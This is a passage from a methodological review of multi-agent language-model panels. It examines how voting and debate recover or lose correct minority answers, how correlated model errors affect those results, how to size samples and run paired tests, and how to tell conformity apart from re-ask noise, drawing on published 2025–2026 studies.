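The process stops when the variance of the most recent marks falls to a threshold. The threshold starts at 9.5 (a standard deviation of about three marks) and rises by 10% at intervals so that the process eventually ends. The software then reports the answer from the round with the lowest variance. This rule measures whether the models give similar marks, not whether they choose the same option. Clarity and completeness account for 60 of the 100 marks, so three models could all give a well-written explanation 90 and still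 disagree about the answer.

V-BReE scored 64.6%, while gpt-oss-20b alone scored 66.0%. With the 469 minority and 132 emergent recoveries already mentioned, the paper's tables allow a comparison, question type by question type, that the authors do not make:

| Models that were right when tested separately | gpt-oss-20b right | V-BReE right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three | 1,480 | 1,338 | −142 |
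| Exactly one | 501 | 469 | −32 |
| None | 0 | 132 | +132 |
| All questions | 1,981 | 1,939 | −42 |

The first column of counts follows from two published figures. gpt-oss-20b was right on about 1,981 questions and was the only model right on 501, so at least one other model was also right on the remaining 1,480. Subtracting both kinds of recovery from V-BReE's 1,939 right answers leaves 1,338. The published accuracies are rounded, so the counts may be off by one or two.

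V-BReE recovered 469 of the 768 questions that exactly one model solved, a minority recovery rate of 61%. That is well above the third that a random pick would give, but always following gpt-oss-20b would have recovered 501, or 65%. To show that the panel does something its best member can't, the paper would need to report how many of the other 267 questions, which only a smaller model solved, V-BReE got right. The subject tables give part of the answer. In engineering, gpt-oss-20b was the only model to solve 34 questions, but V-BReE recovered 52 single-model questions, so at least 18 of those were solved only by a smaller model. In most other subjects, V-BReE recovered fewer single-model questions than gpt-oss-20b had solved.

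The 132 emergent recoveries are the panel's clearest success, but the losses in the top row outnumber them. At least 1,480 questions began with two or more models right, and only 1,338 of them ended with the panel right. The panel therefore lost at least about 140 questions that a plain vote on the separate answers would have got right.

The emergent recovery rate is between about 18% and 47%, as given earlier, depending on how many questions both smaller models solved and gpt-oss-20b missed. That number is unpublished. If there were no such questions, the emergent recovery rate was about 18% and the breakage rate was about 10%. If there were as many as the tables permit, the rates were about 47% and 32%. A higher emergent recovery rate therefore implies a higher breakage rate. The upper extreme is unlikely, since it would mean that the three models were never all right on the same question.

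The paper also doesn't report how a plain vote would have scored. The published figures only narrow that score to between 49% and 65% before ties, so they don't show whether V-BReE beat a vote. The paper also doesn't compare how much computation each method used, although some questions went through more than 23 rounds and gpt-oss-20b needed only one answer per question.

### Did formatting errors help?

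V-BReE's results varied widely by subject. It beat gpt-oss-20b by 17.6 points in engineering but trailed it by 12.4 in economics. Engineering also had the most formatting errors of the kind described earlier. These occur when backslashes in LaTeX, a notation for formulas, break JSON, the strict data format the models had to answer in. Abyazandi and colleagues argue that the errors helped. They suggest that each failure forced further rounds and kept the marks from settling on a wrong answer too soon. They call this the friction paradox and report a correlation of 0.79 between a subject's error rate and V-BReE's lead over gpt-oss-20b.

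That correlation depends heavily on one subject, engineering. Without it, the correlation drops to about 0.44, which could easily be chance with eleven subjects left (p is about 0.18).

Formatting errors could also have produced the engineering result by making the models' separate scores too low. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested two of V-BReE's three models on maths problems that required answers in JSON. With a short handwritten prompt, Qwen2.5-7B solved 47.5% of the problems in the MATH test, but none of its answers were in a usable format. Even with better prompts, the model doubled the backslashes in two of its five runs, and the software failed to recognise answers that were mostly right.

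If the same thing happened when Abyazandi and colleagues tested each model alone, part of V-BReE's lead would come from better formatting, since it had many rounds to produce a readable answer. The sizes are compatible with this, since an error rate of 15.5% on 250 engineering questions is about 39 questions, and V-BReE led there by 44 questions. gpt-oss-20b also scored strangely low in engineering when tested alone, at 38.4%, compared with 76% in physics and chemistry. The paper does not explain how unreadable answers were scored in the separate tests, so this is only a suspicion. Chemistry fits neither account well, since it had the second-highest error rate but a lead of only 0.8 points.

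A follow-up experiment tested whether more rounds help. It used 360 questions free of LaTeX errors, 30 from each subject, and lowered the starting threshold from 9.5 to 2 so that the models had to continue for longer. V-BReE corrected 43 of its previous wrong answers but got 17 questions wrong that it had previously got right. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 57.2% (p = 0.0011 on a standard test for paired results).

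The 50% starting point came from the design of the sample, which contained 180 right and 180 wrong answers. In the full test V-BReE was wrong on only 35.4% of questions, so there was less to repair and more to break. The follow-up repaired 43/180, or 23.9%, of wrong answers and broke 17/180, or 9.4%, of right ones. With the shares from the full test, the expected gain is

$$0.354\times 23.9\%-0.646\times 9.4\%\approx 2.4\text{ points}$$

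The true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6. The extra rounds may well help, but the follow-up doesn't establish that they do on the full test. It also can't confirm the friction paradox, because it excluded the formatting errors that supposedly caused the benefit.

"When AI Ensembles Outvote the Right Answer" also concludes that longer deliberation helps in technical subjects and hurts in law and philosophy. But each subject had only 30 questions, so the fall in law from 50% to 36.7% is a difference of four questions.

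### The figures a report should give

Most of these uncertainties would disappear if the paper had printed a few more counts. Some studies already supply part of what is needed: Pitre and colleagues publish their transition shares separately for panels of three, five and seven agents, and Kankariya and Arık print the number of minority tasks beside the number recovered. At a minimum, a report on a panel should contain:

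- The eight counts from the outcome table, with abstentions and missing answers listed separately. Where subjects differ as much as engineering and economics do here, the counts should be given for each subject too.
- The source of the first answers, either the panel's own round 0 or a separate test, and the way the investigators scored answers that their software could not read.
- The accuracy of a plain vote on the same first answers, including the rule for ties, together with the accuracy of the best member and the oracle ceiling.
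- For panels of different models, the number of minority-correct cases in which each model was the one that was right, and how many of those the panel recovered.
- The result of a no-peer control.
- The spread of the rates over repeated runs or prompts. On 170 minority tasks, for example, Kankariya and Arık found a mean recovery rate of 29.2% across different prompts, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points.
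- The average number of model calls or tokens per question, for the panel and for each simpler alternative.

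## Choosing the models, the questions and the sample size

The choices an investigator makes before discussion begins determine much of what these counts will show. The models and questions determine how many correct minority answers there are to recover, and careless prompting or scoring can add some that aren't real.

### Collecting the answers

Each agent should give its first answer in a separate request that contains only the question and the instructions. If one agent's answer leaks into another's request through a shared conversation history, the round 0 answers will agree more often than if the same models had run separately. An investigator comparing several discussion rules should also store the first answers and start every rule from the same set, as Kwak did. Otherwise, each rule would be tested on different minority-correct cases.

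Before this collection starts, the investigator should fix the prompts and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee that a run is repeatable. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, ran five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, and they warn that the provider's servers may still return different outputs. A higher temperature gives more varied answers, but this may not help. In *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026), three older models estimated weights from photographs. Combining the models helped, but sampling at several temperatures did not help significantly.

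Prompts can also affect which models keep their answers in a debate. In the debates of He and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini was instructed not to change its answer unless it found a genuine logical error in its own reasoning. The instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5 described an agent that "can sometimes be swayed by confident-sounding arguments". Each persona stayed with one model throughout, so the results can't separate the effect of the model from that of its persona. Swapping the personas between models would show which matters.

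The wording of a prompt can put right answers in the minority. In a separate experiment, Ji and colleagues collected 16 answers per question from the model Mimo v2.5. To encourage variety, they varied which option each prompt told the model to consider first. With the model's reasoning switched off, a vote was right on only 20.3% of 11,241 questions, while a judge model that ranked the same answers was right on 57.7%. So on at least 37% of the questions, a right answer was present but did not win the vote. With reasoning switched on, the vote scored 61.8% and the judge 64.8%. The most likely explanation is that the model often adopted the option named in the prompt when it could not reason first.

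The next step is to normalise the answers, so that "0.5" and "1/2" count as the same vote. Otherwise a two-to-one majority can be miscounted as a three-way tie. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) first used a grader that took the first letter it found in a reply as the answer. Correcting the grader changed the measured accuracy of Llama 4 Maverick, a wordy model, by 26 points and that of the average model by 5. Such an error usually makes one model score far below its published results. Reading a few dozen of the answers marked wrong for each model will normally reveal it.

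Unreadable replies and refusals each need their own code, because neither is a wrong answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, replaced unreadable replies with random labels. This did no harm with only 28 such replies among tens of thousands, but 21 of them came from a single model. At a higher failure rate, the same method would count many random labels as votes from the model that failed most often.

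For every round, the log should include the full reply, the extracted answer, the exact model version, the settings and the text the agent received. Chen could regrade every answer without paying for new ones because the original replies had been saved.

Finally, some questions have to stay out of all tuning. A prompt or a number of rounds chosen on the test questions will look better than it is, as will a best member chosen that way. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* uses a sound routine, matching panels for ability on half of the questions, scoring them on the other half, and repeating this for 20 random splits. All runs of a question must fall in the same half, or the same question will be used for both tuning and testing.

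### How correlated errors change what there is to recover

The earlier voting example had three agents with independent errors, each right 70% of the time. Suppose instead that 75% of the questions are easy, and each agent is right on 90% of them, while 25% are hard, and each agent is right on 10% of them. Average accuracy is still 70%, and errors are still independent within each group. Across the whole test, however, errors are correlated, because one agent's error suggests that the question is hard and that the others are probably wrong too.

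| Agents with the right answer | Independent errors | Easy and hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 34.3% | 54.7% |
| Two | 44.1% | 18.9% |
| One | 18.9% | 8.1% |
| None | 2.7% | 18.3% |

The 8.1% is the sum of 0.75 × 2.7% from the easy questions and 0.25 × 24.3% from the hard ones. Correlation makes voting worse, lowering the share of questions with at least two agents right from 78.4% to 73.6%. But it also cuts the share with exactly one agent right by more than half. The extra wrong votes come from questions that no agent got right.

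He and colleagues make a common claim about panels, that correlated errors cause the majority "to systematically suppress correct minority opinions". As evidence, they report that the minority was right in about a quarter of their split votes. Independent errors would produce the same figure. If three independent agents are each right 74.5% of the time and wrong agents always agree with each other, the minority is right in 25.5% of two-to-one splits. In the table above, correlation changes how often the panel splits, but the lone agent is right in 30% of the splits in both columns (18.9 out of 63.0, and 8.1 out of 27.0).

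The claim has a better case if "correlated" means that wrong models choose the same wrong answer. Two wrong agents outvote a right one only if they agree; otherwise there is a tie. The researchers behind the generative-process study make this distinction by writing the rate of shared wrong answers as a product:

$$\text{shared wrong answers}=J\times E$$

J is the fraction of questions that both models get wrong, out of those that at least one gets wrong. E is how often their answers match when both are wrong. A higher J means fewer questions with only one right agent and more with none. A higher E means that more right answers are outvoted instead of tied.

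Kim, Garg and colleagues measured E on two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Among 71 models answering four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

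Multiplying these rates by the shares of lone right agents gives a rough test of the claim:

| Lone right agent and a wrong majority | Ten options (mostly) | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, random wrong answers | 18.9% × 0.127 = 2.4% | 18.9% × 0.333 = 6.3% |
| Easy and hard questions, measured agreement | 8.1% × 0.423 = 3.4% | 8.1% × 0.60 = 4.9% |

Correlation produces more outvoted minorities with ten options, because two random errors would rarely have coincided, but fewer with four. The accuracies are invented, and E may be lower on questions that a third model gets right, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the exact percentages. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on the number of options and on which kind of correlation is stronger.

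### How correlated current models are

Better models make more similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the observed agreement between two models, calculated from the probabilities they give to each option, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. The correction is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five bands by accuracy, compared each model only with models from other developers in its band, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same trend after allowing for shared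 developers and, where they had the data, shared architecture.

These models are now old, but newer ones are also strongly correlated. Kohli asked nine models from seven families, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how one sentence relates to another. With k voters and an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

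The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine were right on 29% of the items and all nine were wrong on 5.1%, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one item in a thousand.

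Kohli also tested whether shared difficulty explained the panel's shortfall against independent voting, measuring difficulty by the disagreement among 100 human annotators. It explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. Questions may still divide into easy and hard ones, but this result suggests that those that are hard for models are often not the ones that divide people. A pilot run is therefore a better way than human ratings to find questions on which a panel will split.

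Pairwise correlations also can't replace a direct count of the cases where no model is correct. Chen proves that for three or more models, the same pairwise correlations can occur with different rates of all of them being wrong. In a pool of 67 models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all the models failed on the same 5.2% of problems in a maths test. A standard statistical model that Chen fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%.

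### What mixing vendors changes

Using models from different companies reduces the correlation, but usually not by much. In Kim and colleagues' data, two wrong models from the same company gave the same answer 6.6 points more often on one leaderboard and 2.2 points more often on the other, with other features held constant. On a mixed test, Chen's correlations were 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 across families. On MMLU-Pro, they were 0.40 and 0.38.

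Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may achieve so little. If two models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

$$P(\text{both wrong})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

For two models that are each wrong 30% of the time, the chance that both are wrong is 9% + 21% × ρ. In tests on true and false statements by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models across families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example, that would reduce the chance of a joint error from 16.6% to 14.5%. The rate at which both models accepted the same false statement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models' verdicts it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. These verdicts came from the models' internal activations, so the figures may not carry over to written answers.

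Using models from different vendors does not always make their errors less similar. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma judge and a larger Qwen judge from Alibaba made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes.

Choosing models by how they behave works better. The generative-process study compared how 38 models structured their replies to unrelated open-ended prompts, and used the comparison to assemble panels of five. The most varied panels gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other panels of equal ability.

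Equal ability matters because a varied panel with weak members can do worse than its best model. Across all 455 possible panels of three from a pool of 15 models, Chen found that a vote scored 2 points below the best member on the easier test and 10 points below on the harder one. When the members were similarly accurate, a mixed panel of three beat three samples from the best single model by 2.7 points on average. Similar accuracy also helps in measuring recovery, because otherwise the right minority would nearly always be the same strong model.

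### How common right minorities are

The most detailed published counts come from He and colleagues, who counted the votes at the end of the debate.

| Test | Questions | Two-to-one splits | Minority right | Share of splits | Vote accuracy | Oracle ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 96 | 33 | 14 | 42.4% | 71.9% | 86.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 253 | 115 | 54 | 47.0% | 54.9% | 76.3% |
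| GSM8K | 137 | 76 | 16 | 21.1% | 70.8% | 82.5% |
| MMLU-STEM | 726 | 236 | 49 | 20.8% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 210 | 76 | 21 | 27.6% | 62.4% | 72.4% |
| WinoGrande | 332 | 150 | 21 | 14.0% | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| All | 1,754 | 686 | 175 | 25.5% | 74.3% | 84.3% |

The ceiling here is the share of questions where either the vote or a minority was right, so it leaves out right answers that an agent abandoned during the debate. The three models were GPT-4o-mini from 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash from around the start of 2025 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from late 2025. All three are well behind the models of December 2026.

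The GSM8K row looks odd because a vote among these models scored 70.8% on grade-school maths, while a vote among three copies of a 2023 ChatGPT model scored 81% in Du and colleagues' experiments. Either the sample favoured contested questions or the software failed to count equal numbers as the same answer. The paper doesn't explain how its authors chose the questions, so the overall 25.5% is not a reliable estimate for these tests, let alone others.

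WinoGrande can be used to check the claim about suppression because its questions have only two options, so three agents either agree or split two to one, with one side right. The published figures imply that all three agents were right on 152 questions, two on 129, one on 21 and none on 30, for an average accuracy of 73.8%. If three equally accurate agents made independent errors, exactly one would be right on about 15% of questions and none on about 2%. The observed shares are 6.3% and 9.0%. As in the example of easy and hard questions, there are fewer right minorities and more shared failures than independent errors would produce. The debate probably contributed, since discussion also makes agents agree.

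Newer studies rarely count minority-correct cases, but several report how far a panel falls short of its oracle ceiling. Ji and colleagues put 2,450 difficult medical questions to five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At least one of the five first answers was right on about 55% of the questions, and the system scored 13 to 14 points below that ceiling, depending on how it combined the answers. Larger panels don't necessarily help. When Pitre and colleagues went from three agents to seven, failures did not become significantly rarer, and the panel suppressed correct minorities more often.

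Ceilings from large pools are misleading because at least one model is likely to be right by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% and the best model 90.5%, while at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper concludes that the collective "knows" the answer, but on four-option questions, at least one of 15 agents guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. Likewise, in *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, only one of 359 multiple-choice questions was missed by every model. Investigators should calculate the ceiling for the panel they will run.

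Multiple-choice tests are also a poor source of none-correct cases when the panel is large. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found only 160 questions out of more than 12,000 that all 37 of its models missed. Such cases can be more common when the answer options are removed. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions with and without the options. Every model missed the same 10 questions (12.7%) when they had to write their own answers, but there were no such questions when the options were shown. Open questions therefore suit a study of emergent recovery, though they are harder to score, and Chen needed a panel of five judge models.

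The test should also be hard enough to produce plenty of eligible cases, in which only one agent is right. If three agents make independent errors and each is right 50% of the time, exactly one is right on 37.5% of questions. That share falls to 2.7% at 90% accuracy and about 0.3% at 97%. As models improve, a test that once produced plenty of eligible cases will stop doing so.

### How many questions

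The precision of a recovery rate depends on the number of eligible cases, not on the size of the test. If n minority-correct cases give a recovery rate r, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

With 175 cases and a rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.21/175), or about 7 points either way. The true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 23% to 37%, even though the test had 1,754 questions. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

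| Margin around a 30% rate | Eligible cases | Questions if 10% are eligible | Questions if 3% are eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 81 | 810 | 2,700 |
| ±7 points | 165 | 1,650 | 5,500 |
| ±5 points | 323 | 3,230 | 10,800 |
| ±3 points | 897 | 8,970 | 29,900 |

A pilot of a few hundred questions is enough to estimate the eligible share and find the right column. The none-correct cases need the same calculation, and they may be much rarer. It is easier to collect eligible cases by selecting questions on which the agents split, but the sample then can't be used to estimate how common such cases are, and its overall accuracy means little.

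The formula is unreliable for small counts. The 14 ARC-Challenge questions on which a minority was right would give a margin of about 24 points, and if a panel recovered none of them, the formula would give a margin of zero. An exact binomial interval avoids this problem. Chen used one for the multiple-choice science test, where all the models were wrong on none of the 130 questions, and found that the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

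### Comparing two panels

When two panels answer the same questions, the comparison should be paired. McNemar's test does this by setting aside every question on which both panels are right or both are wrong. If the panels are equally good, each remaining question is as likely to favour one as the other. The follow-up by Abyazandi and colleagues had 43 gains and 17 losses. Its p-value of 0.0011 is the probability that 60 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly.

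This test needs more information than the two recovery rates. Suppose panel X recovers 52 of 175 minority-correct cases and panel Y recovers 70.

| | Only Y recovers | Only X recovers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panels mostly recover the same cases | 28 | 10 | 0.005 |
| The panels mostly recover different cases | 58 | 40 | 0.09 |

The rates are 30% and 40% in both rows, but only the first row is strong evidence that Y is better. A report that compares panels should therefore print the two counts of disagreements. The test requires both panels to start from the same stored first answers, because otherwise they don't have the same 175 cases.

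Many studies run each question several times, but repeated runs are not new questions. Ji and colleagues ran 2,450 questions three times each, for 7,350 results. If results for the same question had a correlation of 0.8, each set of three runs would be worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.8), or 1.15, independent results by Kohli's formula, and the whole experiment about 2,830. Treating all 7,350 as independent would make the margin of error too small.

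Resampling by question, a form of the bootstrap, solves this without estimating the correlation. Ji and colleagues drew 2,450 questions at random, with repeats allowed, and kept all three runs of each question together. They calculated the difference between two systems on this sample, repeated this 10,000 times, and took the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval. An open discussion beat a plain vote by 1.14 points, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.90. A second system, which pooled the agents' evidence anonymously, gained 0.83 points, but its interval ran from −0.05 to 1.74, so the gain could be due to chance.

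The same procedure works for a recovery rate. Each new sample contains a different number of minority-correct cases, so the investigator has to recount both c and d every time. The interval then also reflects uncertainty about how many cases are eligible.

Resampling questions only accounts for uncertainty about the questions. A conclusion about panels in general also needs many models, and panels that share members are not independent. When Chen compared the 455 panels of three, treating them as independent made the interval about three times too narrow. The generative-process study dealt with this by resampling its 38 models instead of the 703 pairs they form. A study of one panel of three has too few models to do this, so its interval applies only to those three models.

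## Telling conformity from second thoughts and persuasion

When an agent switches from C to A after seeing that two others answered A, an investigator can't tell from the log alone whether it conformed, would have switched if simply asked again, or was persuaded by a good argument. To find out, the investigator has to vary what the agent sees while keeping everything else the same.

### One first answer, three second answers

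Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran the most complete experiment of this kind. Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, separately answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. They disagreed on 1,048 of them, and 1,040 of those have second-round records. With five agents per question, that gives 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again in three separate calls, all starting from the same first answer:

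1. The first prompt contained the question, the options and the agent's own first answer. This is the no-peer control.
2. The second prompt added the answers of the other four agents.
3. The third prompt added their reasoning as well.

All three prompts made the same request: "Please reconsider this question based on the above information." The wording has to match because it affects how often agents change their answers. In a side test on science questions, agents working alone changed 8.8% of their answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. A control that only told agents to answer again would have made the peers look more influential than they were.

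| What the agent saw | Changed its answer | Right afterwards (disputed questions) | Majority vote right (all 4,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first answers) | – | 36.9% | 76.22% |
| Its own first answer | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| The peers' answers too | 46.8% | 44.5% | 77.18% |
| The peers' answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% |

Agents changed about half of their answers after seeing their peers, but they also changed 37% of them with no peers at all.

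Hao and colleagues therefore count a switch as "strict conformity" only if the agent kept its answer when asked again alone but changed to a peer's answer when it saw the others' answers. The agent kept its answer when asked alone in 3,277 pairs, and in 960 of these (29.3%) it changed to a peer's answer when it saw them. The agents could not see their peers' reasoning at this stage, so they had no arguments to weigh. An agent might still have used a peer's answer as a hint, worked through the question again and found that the peer was right.

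### A single control run leaves some chance in

The published counts also show how the first two conditions overlap:

| | Kept its answer after seeing the peers' answers | Changed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its answer when alone | 2,183 | 1,094 | 3,277 |
| Changed it when alone | 581 | 1,342 | 1,923 |
| Total | 2,764 | 2,436 | 5,200 |

Of the 1,094 cases, 960 were strict conformity. In the other 134, the agent switched to an answer that no peer had given.

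In 581 pairs, the agent changed its answer when re-asked alone but kept it after seeing its peers. If peers had no effect, seeing them would be the same as another re-ask, and chance would produce about as many pairs where the agent kept its answer alone but changed it after seeing its peers. Many of the 1,094 pairs of that second kind may therefore be agents that happened to repeat themselves in the control and would have changed on another try. The comparison is rough because peers who agree with an agent can also keep it from changing.

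A second no-peer run would give a better estimate by showing how many agents that were stable in the first run switch to a peer's answer in the second. The investigator could then subtract that share from the 29.3%. Answers often change by chance even at a temperature of zero. On the science questions, GPT-4o gave different answers in 22.4% of the comparisons between identical first-round calls.

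Models also differ greatly in how often they change their answers when working alone. Hao and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models, giving a panel of copies of each model the MMLU-Pro questions on which those copies disagreed. The last column is calculated from their published counts.

| Model | Changed its answer alone | Adopted a peer's answer, of those stable alone |
|---|---|---|
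| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.9% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 29% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 74.1% | 39% |

The least stable model also has the highest conformity rate. This would be expected if the last column counts some chance changes as conformity, but uncertain models may also adopt their peers' answers more readily. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% of its answers after seeing its peers' answers, so seeing them made it more stable.

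### Most conformity does no harm, but lone right agents are vulnerable

Of the 960 cases of strict conformity, 295 went from right to wrong, 349 from wrong to right, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. A conformity rate is therefore a poor measure of harm. The split depends partly on whether agents had a right peer to follow. Of the 1,811 wrong answers that agents kept when alone, 891 came from agents that had none.

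The number of peers that gave the same first answer matters more than the overall rate. The next table covers only agents that were right at first and kept their answer when asked again alone.

| Peers with the same first answer | Agents | Switched to a wrong peer answer (answers only) | Switched (answers and reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| 1 | 238 | 41.6% | 61.3% |
| 2 | 362 | 22.4% | 24.9% |
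| 3 | 768 | 6.3% | 6.5% |

Agents that were alone with the right answer gave it up in about two thirds of cases after seeing the other agents' answers, and almost always after reading their reasoning too. Minority recovery depends on these agents. Agents that were alone with a wrong answer, and had at least one peer with the right one, moved to the right answer 60.1% of the time when they saw only answers and 75.8% when they also saw reasoning.

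For the panel, these gains and losses cancelled out. Asking the agents again individually corrected the majority vote on 130 questions and made it wrong on 75 others, a gain of 1.12 points over the first vote. Compared with that re-ask, full discussion corrected the vote on 107 questions, made it wrong on another 107, and used 57% more tokens. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −0.59 to +0.59 points, so a small effect in either direction is possible. Comparing only the first vote with the vote after discussion would have wrongly attributed the whole 1.12-point gain to the peers' influence.

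Reducing conformity doesn't always help either. Hao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which agents would adopt a peer's answer, then told the 20% it rated most likely to do so not to change their answers merely because others disagreed. Switches from right to wrong fell by 1.4 points in this group and switches from wrong to right fell by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy.

### Head counts and arguments

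In a real discussion, more peers tend to be right on easy questions, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of how many peers are right. Hao and colleagues therefore constructed the peers' answers. They chose 250 questions on which an agent had been wrong and had kept its answer when alone, and showed the agent four peer answers with no reasoning attached.

| Right peers out of four | Agent right afterwards |
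|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

In the first two rows, three peers backed the same wrong answer and only the fourth peer's answer changed, so a single right peer added 8.4 points. A second right peer added 47.2. No peer gave reasons, so the number of peers backing each answer probably accounts for most of this jump. The agents may also have had some ability to recognise the right answer, because they chose it more than half the time when the peers were evenly split.

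An agent that changes its answer only after reading its peers' reasoning has not necessarily found a good argument. In the main experiment, there were 487 agent-question pairs in which the agent kept its answer when alone and after seeing its peers' answers, but switched to a peer's answer after seeing their reasoning. Of these switches, 146 went from wrong to right and 166 from right to wrong.

Another test kept the wrong answer fixed and varied what a single peer added to it: nothing, an assertion that it was correct, generic text that never addressed the question, or a plausible but faulty solution.

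| What came with the wrong answer | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| An assertion that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible faulty solution | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Compared with a bare assertion, generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely. The faulty solution had the strongest effect on all three models. These percentages are too high to represent ordinary discussion, because Hao and colleagues selected 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. The prompts also told each model that it had previously given the right answer, but GPT-4o had done so in only 253 cases. The texts also differed in length, so the test can't isolate the effect of the explanation's quality.

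### Scripted peers

In many studies of conformity, the researchers write the other participants' answers themselves instead of running a panel, much as Asch instructed his accomplices. This puts every model under the same pressure and guarantees enough wrong majorities to study. But it can't show how often a real panel loses a right answer, because the researchers decide how often the majority is wrong.

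Two papers from 2025 established the method for language models. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, had six scripted peers give the same wrong answer before the model replied. They defined the conformity rate as

$$\text{CR}=\frac{\#\{\text{right alone, wrong with peers}\}}{\#\{\text{right alone}\}}$$

For GPT-4o the rate was 24.4%. The formula counts every new error, including answers that no peer gave, and it doesn't subtract the errors that a plain re-ask would produce, which can be numerous. In the main experiment by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o lost 452 of its 1,918 right answers, or 23.6%, when asked again with no peers. Those questions were all disputed, and answers to disputed questions are less stable, so the similar figures don't show that the effect Weng and colleagues found was noise. Measuring how much of it was noise would require a re-ask on their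 own questions.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses a stricter definition that counts only switches to the majority's wrong answer. This removes the first problem but not the second.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, added a different control by comparing scripted peers that all gave the same wrong answer with peers that gave wrong answers picked at random. With Llama-3-8B on general-knowledge questions, accuracy fell sharply when the peers all gave the same wrong answer but barely changed when their wrong answers were random, so the dialogue format alone did not cause the loss. Zhu and colleagues also found that models were more likely to yield on questions where they had been less confident at first.

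### The same answer with no speaker

A model that reads a scripted peer message could be reacting to the speaker or to the answer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the two by inserting the same wrong answer with and without attributing it to a speaker. They tested six small open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and measured how often the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

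| What the researchers inserted before the second answer | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six lines naming an option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| "The answer is X", six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same statement from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same answer from named, conversational peers | 66.8% |
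| The same statement from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Most of the effect remained without a speaker, and labels such as "Person 1" reduced it. The wrong answer was always the model's highest-ranked wrong option, which made it easy to accept. Hu and Qu suggest that the models treat the inserted text as evidence. They recommend reporting four figures: the re-ask rate, the rate with no speaker, the rate with labelled speakers, and the difference between the last two. That difference matters for any claim that models respond to social pressure, but it may not matter to someone who runs a panel, because an outvoted right answer is lost whatever the cause.

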